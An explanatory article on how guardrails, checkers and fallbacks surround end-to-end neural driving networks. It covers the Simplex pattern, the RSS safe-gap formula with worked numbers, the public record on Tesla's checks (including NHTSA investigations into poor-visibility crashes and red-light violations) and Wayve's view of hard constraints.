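# Safety guardrails around end-to-end neural driving policies

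## How a learned driver works and what a guardrail around it does

A self-driving car has to turn sensor data into steering, throttle and braking many times a second. For most of the field's history, engineers split that job among separate programs and wrote many of the rules by hand. Over the past decade, a growing number of developers have instead trained a single neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, to do most of the job. Such a network is called an end-to-end driving policy. It can respond to cues that no programmer listed, but nobody can predict what it will do at the next junction by reading its code. Many developers therefore put other software between the network and the car's controls. They call this software a guardian, a guardrail or a validation layer, and the designs vary considerably.

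### One braking decision, two ways

Suppose a car is following a van at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the van's driver brakes.

In the older design, a modular stack, separate parts handle the decision in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) collect raw data, and a localization layer finds the car's position on its map. Perception software detects the van and draws a box around it. A prediction module forecasts where that box will go over the next several seconds. A planning module then produces a trajectory (the positions and speeds the car should have over those seconds), and a control layer turns it into brake pressure.

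The parts of a modular system pass each other an intermediate representation, a description of the scene that people and programs can read. If the car brakes late, an engineer can check the log to see whether perception placed the van too far away or the planner reacted too slowly. But the planner receives only the information that the format has room for. If the format includes a van's position and speed but not its brake lights, the planner gets no signal when the lights come on. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) lists this loss of information among the risks of the modular design, along with errors that build up from one part to the next because engineers tune each part to its own target.

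In the end-to-end version, the same camera images go in and a trajectory that slows down comes out, with layers of numbers in between. During training, engineers typically compare the network's output with what a human driver did and adjust all the layers together, so the driving result also shapes the early image-processing layers. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), describes this joint optimization of perception and planning as the approach's main benefit over the modular pipeline. Brake lights will influence the output if they helped to predict human braking in the training data. But no particular number in the network stands for "van" unless the developers also trained the network to report vans.

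### Three things called "end-to-end"

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded. They have a point, because it covers at least three designs, which give a guardrail very different amounts of information to work with.

The narrowest kind of learned driver is a network that turns pixels into commands. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe the best-known example, which they built at the chipmaker NVIDIA, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their network took images from one forward camera and produced a steering command. It had about 250,000 adjustable parameters and learned from less than a hundred hours of human driving, without labels for lanes or road edges. Excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, it steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive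 in New Jersey, and it covered ten miles of a multi-lane highway without human intervention. It only steered, so the human would have had to respond to the braking van. Bojarski and colleagues also remark that the network can't be cleanly divided into a part that recognizes the road and a part that steers. Software that checks such a network receives only a steering angle.

UniAD, by Hu and colleagues, is also called end-to-end but is built quite differently. The network tracks other road users, maps lanes, forecasts movements, predicts which cells of a grid around the car will be occupied, and plans a path. Its parts exchange learned vectors instead of boxes, and all of them are trained to serve the final plan, yet programs can still decode the objects, lanes and occupied cells. When the trained network runs, an optimizer makes a small correction to the planned path. One term in its objective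 pulls the path toward the network's original plan, and another pushes it away from cells the network expects to be occupied. This helps when the network has predicted the scene correctly but planned badly. If it has missed the van altogether, the optimizer has no predicted occupied cells from the van to steer the path away from.

In its loosest use, "end-to-end" covers a jointly trained planner inside a larger system. The mapping from sensors to trajectory is learned, but hand-written or separately verified software surrounds it: a route planner, a map, an output filter and a conventional controller. Guan and colleagues' definition allows this. They count a system as end-to-end when its learned parts are trained around the final driving behaviour, and they name safety filters among the structures that such systems often keep.

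Companies can use "end-to-end" for a car with nothing between the network and the brakes, or for one with many other components in between. The objection that nobody can check an end-to-end system is much stronger against a network that turns pixels directly into commands than against one that also outputs a list of the objects it detects, though whether that list is reliable is a separate question.

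A small network called ALVINN steered a car on public roads in 1989, and the 2016 NVIDIA paper revived the idea with far more data and computing power. As late as 2023, Hu and colleagues wrote that most industrial systems ran separate models for separate tasks. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, moved city driving to one end-to-end network. As of October 2026, developers disagree mostly about what to put around the learned driver. Waymo validates every trajectory its driver proposes, NVIDIA runs a classical stack in parallel, and Mobileye adds a guardian and a fallback.

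### Driver, checker, fallback

Most of these arrangements are variations on one pattern. The driver, in this case the learned policy, proposes a trajectory, and a checker accepts, corrects or rejects it. If the checker rejects it, a fallback takes over, either a simpler driver or a fixed manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. When there are two or more candidate trajectories, an arbitration rule decides which one the car executes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show the pattern for a whole driving stack under its common engineering name, doer/checker/fallback.

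The idea is older than learned driving and comes largely from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s so that operators of industrial and defence systems could install new control software without shutting anything down. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, point out that running the same program on several computers does not protect against a design mistake, since every copy contains it. Simplex instead pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that somebody has verified. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a fast, unverified program that sorts a list. The system checks in one pass that the result is in order, and runs a slow, verified program if the check fails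 or the fast one is late. With a machine in motion there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct, so the monitor checks only whether the machine, after obeying the command, would still be in a state that the simple controller can handle. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that a second controller, derived from the older 747, can manage. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls.

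The need for a checker to act while the fallback can still stop the car, which is earlier than the last moment at which a skilled driver might have swerved, carries over to the road very well. The 1995 report's assumption that the state of the controlled system can be observed carries over badly, because on a road that state includes the van, its driver and whoever is about to step out from behind it, and the car has only estimates of these. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Safety Shell* that a certifiably safe trajectory is safe only with respect to the objects the system has detected. If the checker uses the learned driver's own picture of the scene, sun glare on the cameras can make both fail at once, which is a common-cause failure.

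Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of disengagements, the moments in supervised test drives when automated driving stopped and the human took over. Faults, meaning things that broke, accounted for 14%. Another 69% came from functional insufficiencies, in which the system worked as built but its design was inadequate for the situation. A spare copy of the same software would not have helped with this larger group. Because the percentages come from supervised testing, they are little help in estimating how often crashes would have followed.

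### What a checker can do, and how it goes wrong

A checker can respond to a proposed trajectory in four ways. One is to accept it, which happens nearly all the time in a car that drives even moderately well.

A guardrail can correct the network's commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a module that tests each command against explicit traffic-safety rules and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. After a replacement, the car stays near the learned plan but makes a movement that the network never proposed. The module works with any end-to-end model "that exposes its scene signals", which a network that only turns pixels into commands does not do.

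If the policy produces several candidate trajectories, the guardrail can choose another one, so the car still follows a trajectory the network proposed. However, all the candidates may share a mistake, for example if the network has missed a van.

The guardrail can also hand control to the fallback. Guan and colleagues mention conservative braking and rule-based lane keeping as typical fallbacks. This is the most drastic response, and it is only as good as the manoeuvre that follows. Hanselaar and colleagues observe that simple fallbacks work poorly on highways, because a car stopped in the fast lane is not in a safe state.

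A checker can also be wrong, either by overriding a safe proposal (a false intervention) or by allowing an unsafe one (a missed hazard). Salako and Muhammad illustrate both errors with a short invented log. In one entry, the car is 22.4 m behind an object and closing at 7.3 m/s, and the checker intervenes although carrying on would have been safe. Two entries later, at 20.9 m and the same closing speed, it allows an unsafe proposal.

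The entry just before the false intervention shows why the two errors are hard to reduce together. In that entry, the gap is 23.1 m, the closing speed is 7.5 m/s, and the intervention was right. Dividing gap by closing speed gives about 3.1 seconds to impact in both cases. A checker that looks only at this number would stop both cars if it intervened below 3.5 seconds, one of them needlessly, and would stop neither if it intervened below 2.5 seconds. Safe and unsafe situations overlap in whatever quantity the checker measures, so moving the threshold mostly reduces one error by increasing the other. Better information can reduce both by distinguishing the two cases.

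False interventions can be dangerous. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a phantom object makes the car less safe if it triggers a harsh fallback. Guan and colleagues warn that emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions if it fires too often, and that cars can freeze and make no progress. False interventions are also hard to count, because once the checker has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened without braking. As Salako and Muhammad note, a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct the alternative from the log, usually in simulation, and the result depends on the model they use.

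### What a check computes

The best-known formula that a driving checker can apply comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, published at Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance systems. RSS tries to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics, and its first common-sense rule is not to hit someone from behind. The question is how much room the rear car needs if the front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear car takes a moment to respond, and at worst it is still accelerating during that moment. In slightly simplified notation the smallest safe gap is:

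> d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ (rho), and a is the strongest acceleration it might apply during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car is assumed to brake no harder than B. If the result is negative, d is set to zero.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The first term is the distance the rear car covers before it responds, 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. The second adds 0.25 m because it may have been speeding up. It would then be travelling at 21 m/s, and stopping at 4 m/s² takes 21² / 8, or about 55.1 m. Subtracting the front car's stopping distance, 20² / 16 = 25 m, leaves a required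 gap of about 40.4 m, roughly two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

A checker that uses the formula compares this distance with the gap that the proposed trajectory would leave. If the gap is below 40.4 m, the situation is "dangerous" under RSS, and a rule called the proper response applies. For half a second the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than 2 m/s², and after that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more for as long as the gap stays unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front.

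The proof holds only if the lead car never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards. Nobody in the rear car can know the true value of B. If it is assumed to be 6 m/s², the required gap falls to about 32 m. If the lead car's braking is assumed to be unlimited, so that it could stop instantly, the gap rises to about 65 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not permit a normal flow of traffic. Whoever chooses B therefore faces the same trade-off between missed hazards and false interventions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set such values.

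The formula also needs both vehicles' speeds and the gap between them, so something has to detect the van first. UniAD's object outputs could supply the van's position and speed, but with the 2016 NVIDIA network the checker would have to get both from another source.

### Who the fallback is

How much the learned driver and its guardrail must achieve depends on whether a human is supervising. The engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, and a human must supervise it the whole time. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions but may ask a human to take over. Hanselaar and colleagues say this is the level where responsibility for safety passes from the driver to the vehicle. At Level 4 the car drives with no human on call, but only within defined limits, such as certain streets or weather.

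At Level 2 the human driver is the fallback and is supposed to watch the road independently of the software. If the software misses the braking van, an attentive driver can still brake. A guardrail that catches only some hazards therefore adds to an existing defence. Its designers have a reason to keep false interventions rare, because a driver who gets tired of phantom braking can switch the system off. All of this depends on the driver paying attention, which people do less reliably the better the car drives.

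At Level 4, the system hands control to an automated fallback rather than a person. The fallback must be able to bring the car to a safe state from any speed and position in which the checker might trigger it, and nobody on board will catch what the checker misses. Results obtained under human supervision therefore can't be assumed to hold at Level 4. The 2016 NVIDIA car steered itself for about 98% of a typical drive, which means a person steered for about 36 seconds of a half-hour trip.

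## Tesla: one network, and what is public about the checks around it

Tesla sells its driving software to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that the owner has to supervise. Tesla also runs robotaxis on the same approach with nobody supervising from inside the car. The company describes the software as a single network, and its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has explained that network in public several times without mentioning a separate checker. Outsiders have to piece together whether the car has one from talks, manuals and regulators' files.

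### The case for one network

Tesla used to build a modular stack. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk at the ICCV computer-vision conference, Elluswamy (2025) said that the modular version was much easier to debug. His team gave it up because human preferences were very hard to write as code. For example, braking early is slow and braking late is uncomfortable, and the right balance between them depends on speed and situation.

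Elluswamy's favourite example is a Tesla on a two-way road that comes to a large puddle and can either drive through it or pull briefly into the oncoming lane. A conventional planner uses cost functions to give each option penalty points for things like crossing the centre line or hitting water, then takes the option with the lowest total. Someone has to set the points beforehand, although the right trade-off depends on how far the car can see and whether anything is coming. In Elluswamy's clip the road ahead is visibly empty, and he thinks it is obvious to any human that the car should go around. A network trained on human driving can learn this trade-off without anyone setting the points. In a post on X summarising the talk, quoted by Teslarati, he wrote that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems", a reference to the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit.

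His second reason concerns the hand-offs between modules, and he illustrates it with two clips of birds. In one, the car waits for the last straggler as chickens cross the road. In the other, it backs up and drives around geese standing in the road. To get the same behaviour from a modular stack, engineers would need a format for passing a bird's intentions from perception to the planner. The format would also have to carry uncertainty, since a planner should treat a doubtful detection differently from a sure one, and Elluswamy says that this is hard to do in practice.

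The third reason is joint training. When engineers train modules separately, gradients, the corrections that training sends back through a network, stop at the border of each module. In the English text of the post, as quoted by the blogger qwagrox, Elluswamy says that gradients in Tesla's network flow from the controls all the way back to the sensor inputs.

He adds that a single network does the same amount of computation every time, so its response time is predictable, while a program with many branches can take longer in some scenes than in others. Elluswamy (2026) also said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk at the CVPR conference in June, that one large model avoids a cycle in which each repair breaks something else.

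One clip from the two talks shows a car ahead losing control on a highway and sliding away from the Tesla's path towards a barrier. The Tesla is already braking at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back into the lane. A rule that reacted only to objects on a collision course would not have triggered braking yet.

Elluswamy openly acknowledges a drawback of this approach. In the full post, which appears in translation in wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), he calculates the size of the input from seven cameras, 36 frames a second, five million pixels a frame and 30 seconds of history, cut into patches of 25 pixels. The result is about 1.5 billion patches, and he rounds the total to 2 billion once maps, audio and motion data are included. The output is two numbers, the next steering and acceleration commands.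 With so many inputs, a network can easily learn to respond to something that merely accompanies a reason to brake, such as shaking tree branches, which is Elluswamy's own example.

qwagrox presses this point against the puddle itself. A network may have learned to swerve when a large dark shiny patch appears in the image, and it would then swerve just as readily for a sheet of black plastic. That is an argument about how such networks learn in general, and it comes with no evidence that Tesla's network makes this mistake. Tesla's answer is data. The fleet drives the equivalent of 500 years every day, and software in the cars picks out rare events for training. But clips chosen for a keynote show that the network can get such cases right and give no idea how often it gets them wrong.

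### Would a checker get in the way?

Elluswamy argues against modular drivers, but most of his arguments don't apply to a component that checks the finished trajectory and blocks it if it is dangerous. A well-designed checker would not stop a car from waiting for a chicken or braking early for a spinning vehicle. A company could accept all his reasons for using a learned driver and still add a checker.

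The puddle is the exception, because a checker with a flat rule against entering the oncoming lane would wrongly stop the detour. A better checker would allow the detour when it is safe. It could do this without making the judgement that Elluswamy says nobody can write down, because checking is easier than choosing here, as it was with Sha's sorted list. Suppose the detour keeps the car in the other lane for 4 seconds at 10 m/s, and an oncoming car might appear at 20 m/s. Together the two would cover 120 metres, so the checker needs at least 120 metres of visibly empty road, plus a margin. A few lines of code can check this, leaving the network to decide whether the puddle is worth avoiding. The check does depend on a reliable estimate of how much empty road the car can see, which glare or fog can spoil.

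In the June talk, Elluswamy asks how anyone can know that an end-to-end system will always work. Part of his answer is that the same network can produce other outputs on request, including 3D occupancy (which parts of the space around the car are filled), vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, and explanations in plain language. If the car parks too close to another, engineers can check the 3D reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the geometry. If the car drives into a closed road, they can check whether the network's written reasoning included the closure.

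The other part is simulation. Tesla has trained a second network to generate the video that all eight cameras would record if the car took a given action. Tesla connects it to the driving network to run closed-loop tests of old failures, such as a night-time pass that came too close to a person walking a dog. Engineers can also alter a recorded highway scene so that a neighbouring car cuts in. Elluswamy says the simulator needs only the same data as the driving network, which makes it inexpensive to train. Sharing data also means that a kind of event missing from the fleet's recordings may be missing from both networks. He hopes that invented scenes can extend the tests beyond the data, but the talk includes no comparison of simulated failures with real ones.

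Both methods are useful, but they are used before a release or after a failure, so neither can stop a bad braking command when the network outputs one on the road.

### What else runs in the car

By its own account, Tesla has many of the intermediate representations that a runtime checker would need. It is less clear whether anything on board uses them to veto a command. Elluswamy said in 2025 that the representations give "some guarantees around the safety" of the system, but he also said that only the control actions matter in the car and that everything else is auxiliary. His examples all involve developers looking for the cause of a mistake. According to the post, building the 3D reconstruction takes about 220 milliseconds, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 4.4 metres. That would be fast enough for some checks but slow for others. A small version of the language reasoning model was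 already running in version 14 of FSD in October 2025, but he describes it as a way to reach a better action in difficult scenes, which makes it part of the driver rather than a separate check.

One sentence in Elluswamy's June 2026 talk seems to describe a checker. Each car has two Tesla-designed chips with separate power supplies. Each chip runs a copy of the neural networks, and the copies "sort of cross check each other". If one chip fails, the other can drive. When both work, Tesla uses both to get better performance. This setup protects against broken hardware but offers little protection against a mistake in what the network learned, as Sha and colleagues warned about identical programs. Elluswamy doesn't say what the car does when the two chips disagree.

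Automatic emergency braking, which stops an ordinary car when a collision looks imminent, would be a more natural backstop. In the June talk Elluswamy claims that people driving with FSD are twice as safe as people driving manually with Tesla's active safety features, a term that usually includes emergency braking. This implies that the features run when a human drives, but he doesn't say whether they also stay on, as a separate program, while the network drives. According to a profile published with the online transcript, he said that the end-to-end system made emergency braking for crossing vehicles possible. If this is right, the braking feature shares at least some parts with the driving network, which would make it a poorer check on that network. The profile is thin evidence, though, because its publisher describes it as AI-verified.

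In the owner's manual, Tesla treats the driver as the safeguard. On the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* page of the edition for the Netherlands, Tesla warns that the car may not always follow traffic rules or react to pedestrians, and that a Model Y "can suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal". Tesla would have little reason to include the warning about swerving if it trusted another component to block every sudden swerve. The page doesn't mention a checker or emergency braking, but a company has no reason to describe its software in a list of warnings, and it has legal reasons to make the list long. The only supervisory system the page describes monitors the driver, and Tesla warns that this system may also fail to raise an alert when the driver isn't paying attention.

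Outside observers have mostly inferred what checks Tesla uses from what such systems need. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Tesla "scrapped its old code" when it moved to the end-to-end design, released to drivers as version 12. The article suggests that Tesla and the British developer Wayve may play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like the story of one big model. It argues that large models are slow, make errors and are hard to debug, so any company close to selling a driverless service will need additional sources of information that are easier to test. This is a reasonable guess, but the concrete detail behind it is a box on a Wayve architecture diagram, and for Tesla it remains a suspicion. The article also quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling single-network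 designs "wildly inadequate" for safe full autonomy, though Waymo competes with Tesla.

A Tesla patent on a trajectory checker would show that its engineers had considered one, but not that its cars use one, since companies patent designs they never ship.

### A monitor for bad visibility

The best evidence that Tesla runs any supervisory layer comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects. Tesla must answer the agency's questions or face fines of up to $27,874 a day, so NHTSA's files are stronger evidence than a conference talk. But little of what Tesla tells the agency becomes public. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for one investigation contained only blacked-out text or Tesla's requests for redaction.

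Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla then built a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to notice when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver. It is a separate check only in a limited sense, because it assesses the images going into the network and not the trajectory coming out. If the view were good and the network planned to drive into the back of a van, the system would not react. When it does detect a poor view, its fallback is the driver.

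In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA names two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks for the size of their training sets, the number of examples that contain fog, glare or dust, and the threshold at which each update triggers. These are questions about trained classifiers, so the monitor is probably a neural network or contains one.

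NHTSA is investigating the monitor because of crashes. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD on was in a fatal crash. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 under the Standing General Order, the federal rule that makes companies report such crashes, and started developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation that October based on four crashes. By 18 March 2026 it had nine, with one death and one injury, and it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before the agency closes an investigation or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, and Electrek reported that NHTSA was examining six more possible cases.

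In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect the glare or dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. An alert that late gives the driver little time to respond. If a car is heading for a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard at 8 m/s², the car covers 30 metres before braking starts and another 25 while stopping. The alert therefore has to come at least 2.75 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle at its original speed. The engineering analysis that NHTSA (2026) opened includes whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver early enough to respond.

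Tesla has told NHTSA that its update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. The company said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" removes the effect of glare. Eleven months later, NHTSA still didn't know which cars had it.

Tesla's own responses revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. This is the most informative detail about a missing or failed check, but it doesn't show which of the two occurred. If a trajectory checker was running and took its list of objects from the same cameras, it had no vehicle to check the trajectory against, which would be a common-cause failure. If no checker was running, the crashes would look the same from outside.

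The July letter also shows that Tesla's engineers, like the designers of any checker, have to trade false alarms against missed detections. NHTSA asks about each update since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, and how those updates affected missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. There may be a good reason, since people learn to ignore a warning that sounds too often, but the system relies on this alert to call on the driver, its only fallback.

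The driver's alertness as the fallback depends partly on what owners believe the car can do. The manual says that direct sun, rain, fog or snow can significantly degrade performance. NHTSA's letter lists fifteen public statements, including Elon Musk's reply that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and a Tesla post about driving in whiteouts. The agency asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the car has. A month before the letter, Elluswamy had told his audience that the car could drive in dense fog, "no problem". NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have realized that the system could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for intervening.

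In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the emails, tests and meeting notes behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had given the agency. NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its title has drawn attention because it suggests that somebody at Tesla regretted losing radar, but it could just as well be ironic or refer to a proposal that the company tested and rejected. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

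These cases can't give a failure rate, because the investigation starts from crashes and so leaves out the times when the monitor worked and the driver took over. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give it a denominator. Some crashes may also be missing, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA opened a separate audit in its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) because many of Tesla's crash reports had arrived months after the crashes.

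Errors run in the other direction too, because NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the driver had already intervened. In one fatal crash, federal accident investigators found that the driver had overridden the software (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). A checker that monitors only the network's commands would not have checked the driver's actions.

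### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, into cars that broke traffic laws although they could apparently detect their surroundings well enough. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Six of the crash reports describe a Tesla that entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of these crashes caused injuries. A further 18 complaints and one media report concern red lights. Another two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports concern cars that entered the opposing lanes, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. By 3 December, when the agency wrote to Tesla, it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports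 and four media reports.

Red lights look like the easiest case for a hand-written check because the rule is short and has few exceptions, but whether a check would have helped depends on what went wrong inside the car. If the network misclassified a red light as green, a checker that relied on the network's reading would have let the car go. If the software had the colour right and the car went anyway, a one-line rule would have stopped it. Public reports hint at both. Some drivers complained that the screen displayed the wrong signal colour, which points to misclassification. At least some of the crashes seem to have involved cars that stopped completely and then drove off while the light was still red. A full stop suggests that the network responded to the light at first, but it doesn't show what changed a few seconds later.

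In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation. It asks how the system classified the signal, whether that classification was correct and agreed with the map, what movement the car planned, and what it displayed to the driver. It also asks how FSD resolves conflicts between the map and the cameras, and about cases in which the display and the planned movement disagreed. A detailed answer would nearly settle whether anything in the car compares the planned movement with the signal. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer the question about mileage and fleet size, and the other answers were due on 19 January.

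In the opening document, NHTSA reports that several of the incidents took place at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and that it understands Tesla has since "taken action" there. It doesn't describe the action. Tesla may have retrained the network with examples from Joppa, corrected the map data that the network receives, or written a rule for that spot. Only the last would show that hand-written code can still change the network's output.

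Moving into the oncoming lane, which Elluswamy presents as good judgement in the puddle example, is also one of the two main behaviours that NHTSA is investigating as a defect. A network that has learned to cross the line in some situations will sometimes cross it at the wrong time. NHTSA says that in some incidents the car changed into an opposing lane with little notice or chance to intervene. Its investigation focuses on whether sudden movements by FSD defeat the supervision that a Level 2 system depends on. In a car travelling at 15 m/s with a lane line one metre to its left, the supervisor may have about a second to react. A checker that needs a tenth of a second could intervene in that time, but most people could not.

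These cases can't show how often FSD breaks the law, because complaints reach the agency haphazardly. But if the reports are accurate, any checks Tesla runs around the network didn't stop these cars. Tesla may have no checker, a checker that misread the same signals, or one that deals only with collisions and ignores traffic law. We can't assume it uses a strict legal filter, because it has at times taught its cars habits that the law forbids, such as rolling stops.

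### Robotaxis and the European approvals

A missing checker would matter most in the driverless service, because no person in the car makes up for it. Tesla launched the service around June 2025 in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and by June 2026, according to Elluswamy, it ran unsupervised in Austin, Houston and Dallas. He shows a clip in which cyclists fall into the path of an empty Tesla, which swerves around them and returns to its lane. On 8 May 2025, before the launch, NHTSA wrote to Tesla to ask how it planned to evaluate the cars, Smart Cities Dive reported. The letter was part of the visibility investigation, so the agency was already asking what would happen in sun glare with no driver to warn.

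Crash reports from robotaxis ought to be cleaner evidence than those from private cars, because a missed hazard is the software's failure and nobody has to work out whether the owner was paying attention. But the reports don't show which part of the software failed. If a robotaxi hits a parked car, the network may have had no checker, or the checker may have shared the network's mistake or reacted correctly but too late. Telling these cases apart requires the internal log of the proposed trajectory, any check of it, and the command that reached the brakes. NHTSA has asked for roughly this kind of data about FSD in private cars. A low crash count would be just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect a good network, a good checker, or easy streets and low speeds.

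Tesla had begun to ship FSD (Supervised) in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania by June 2026, and it advises new European owners to be "extra attentive and overly cautious". Elluswamy said the company had convinced the authorities that the system was "extremely safe", but he didn't say what they had examined. He also said Tesla was working with other governments on further approvals. Approval of a Level 2 system can rely heavily on the supervising driver, so it doesn't imply that officials found a separate checker or asked for one. The architecture section of an approval file would be more informative than the approval, particularly if it described what happens between the network's output and the brakes.

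## Wayve: safety designed into a learned driver

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, licenses its driving software, mostly to carmakers. Like Tesla, and for much the same reasons, it trains one network to turn sensor data into motion without hand-written driving rules. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, is blunter than Elluswamy about the limits of data. He thinks more data alone won't make such a network safe, so the architecture has to help. He has said far less about what that architecture contains, and in many cars another company will supply part of it.

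### Broken parts and bad decisions

In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall agreed with the host's description of Wayve's system as sensor data in, motion out and a very large network in between. But he said Wayve can't "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". In a driving network, a hallucination would be something like braking for an object that isn't there or planning a path through a real one. Kendall wants an end-to-end architecture that is also "functionally safe" and supports "a robust behavioral safety case".

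Functional safety deals with faults, such as a camera cable coming loose or a chip overheating and no longer sending trajectories. Engineers list these faults in advance and design the car so that each one either does no harm or leads to a controlled stop.

Behavioural safety is about what the car does when nothing has broken. Kendall describes a drive in which a road worker was rolling out something like a carpet at a pedestrian crossing but did not want to cross. The car had to work out whether it could pass without yielding. The network could get this wrong even if every camera and chip worked perfectly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A behavioural safety case has to make that argument about the car's decisions.

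The second task is probably larger, since inadequate design caused far more disengagements than broken parts did in the analysis that Hanselaar and colleagues cite. It is also harder to finish, because engineers can list a car's parts but not everything that might happen at a crossing.

Kendall's remark about data is narrower than it sounds. Later in the interview he says he is sure that scaling up Wayve's current approach would eventually produce Level 5 driving, meaning driving anywhere without a human. With unlimited data, he says, the network would be a lookup table of past experience. But no company could collect or pay for that much data, so some situations will always be new to the network. Wayve can hope that the network generalizes to them, or add something outside it to catch failures.

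### Kendall's objection to hard constraints

Kendall is sceptical of the most obvious way to do the latter, which is to combine a rule-based stack with a learned one. He says some people in the industry want end-to-end AI "with hard constraints or with safety guarantees", but he thinks combining the two stacks can often produce "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity.

He doesn't explain how, but it might happen through a rule to stop for any person at a crossing. That rule would halt the car in front of the man with the carpet, making it clumsy in the same way as the old stack. The car would also still make any network mistakes that the rules don't cover, and the company would have two systems to maintain. This is a good argument against blending two complete drivers. It is weaker against a small checker that steps in only when a collision is otherwise unavoidable, since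 that checker wouldn't intervene in the case of the man with the carpet.

Functional safety also seems to require some hard limits. If the computer stops producing trajectories, a simple mechanism has to stop the car. Kendall's two positions are consistent if simple mechanisms guard against broken parts and the network handles everything that takes judgement. This is only a plausible reading, since he never says so himself.

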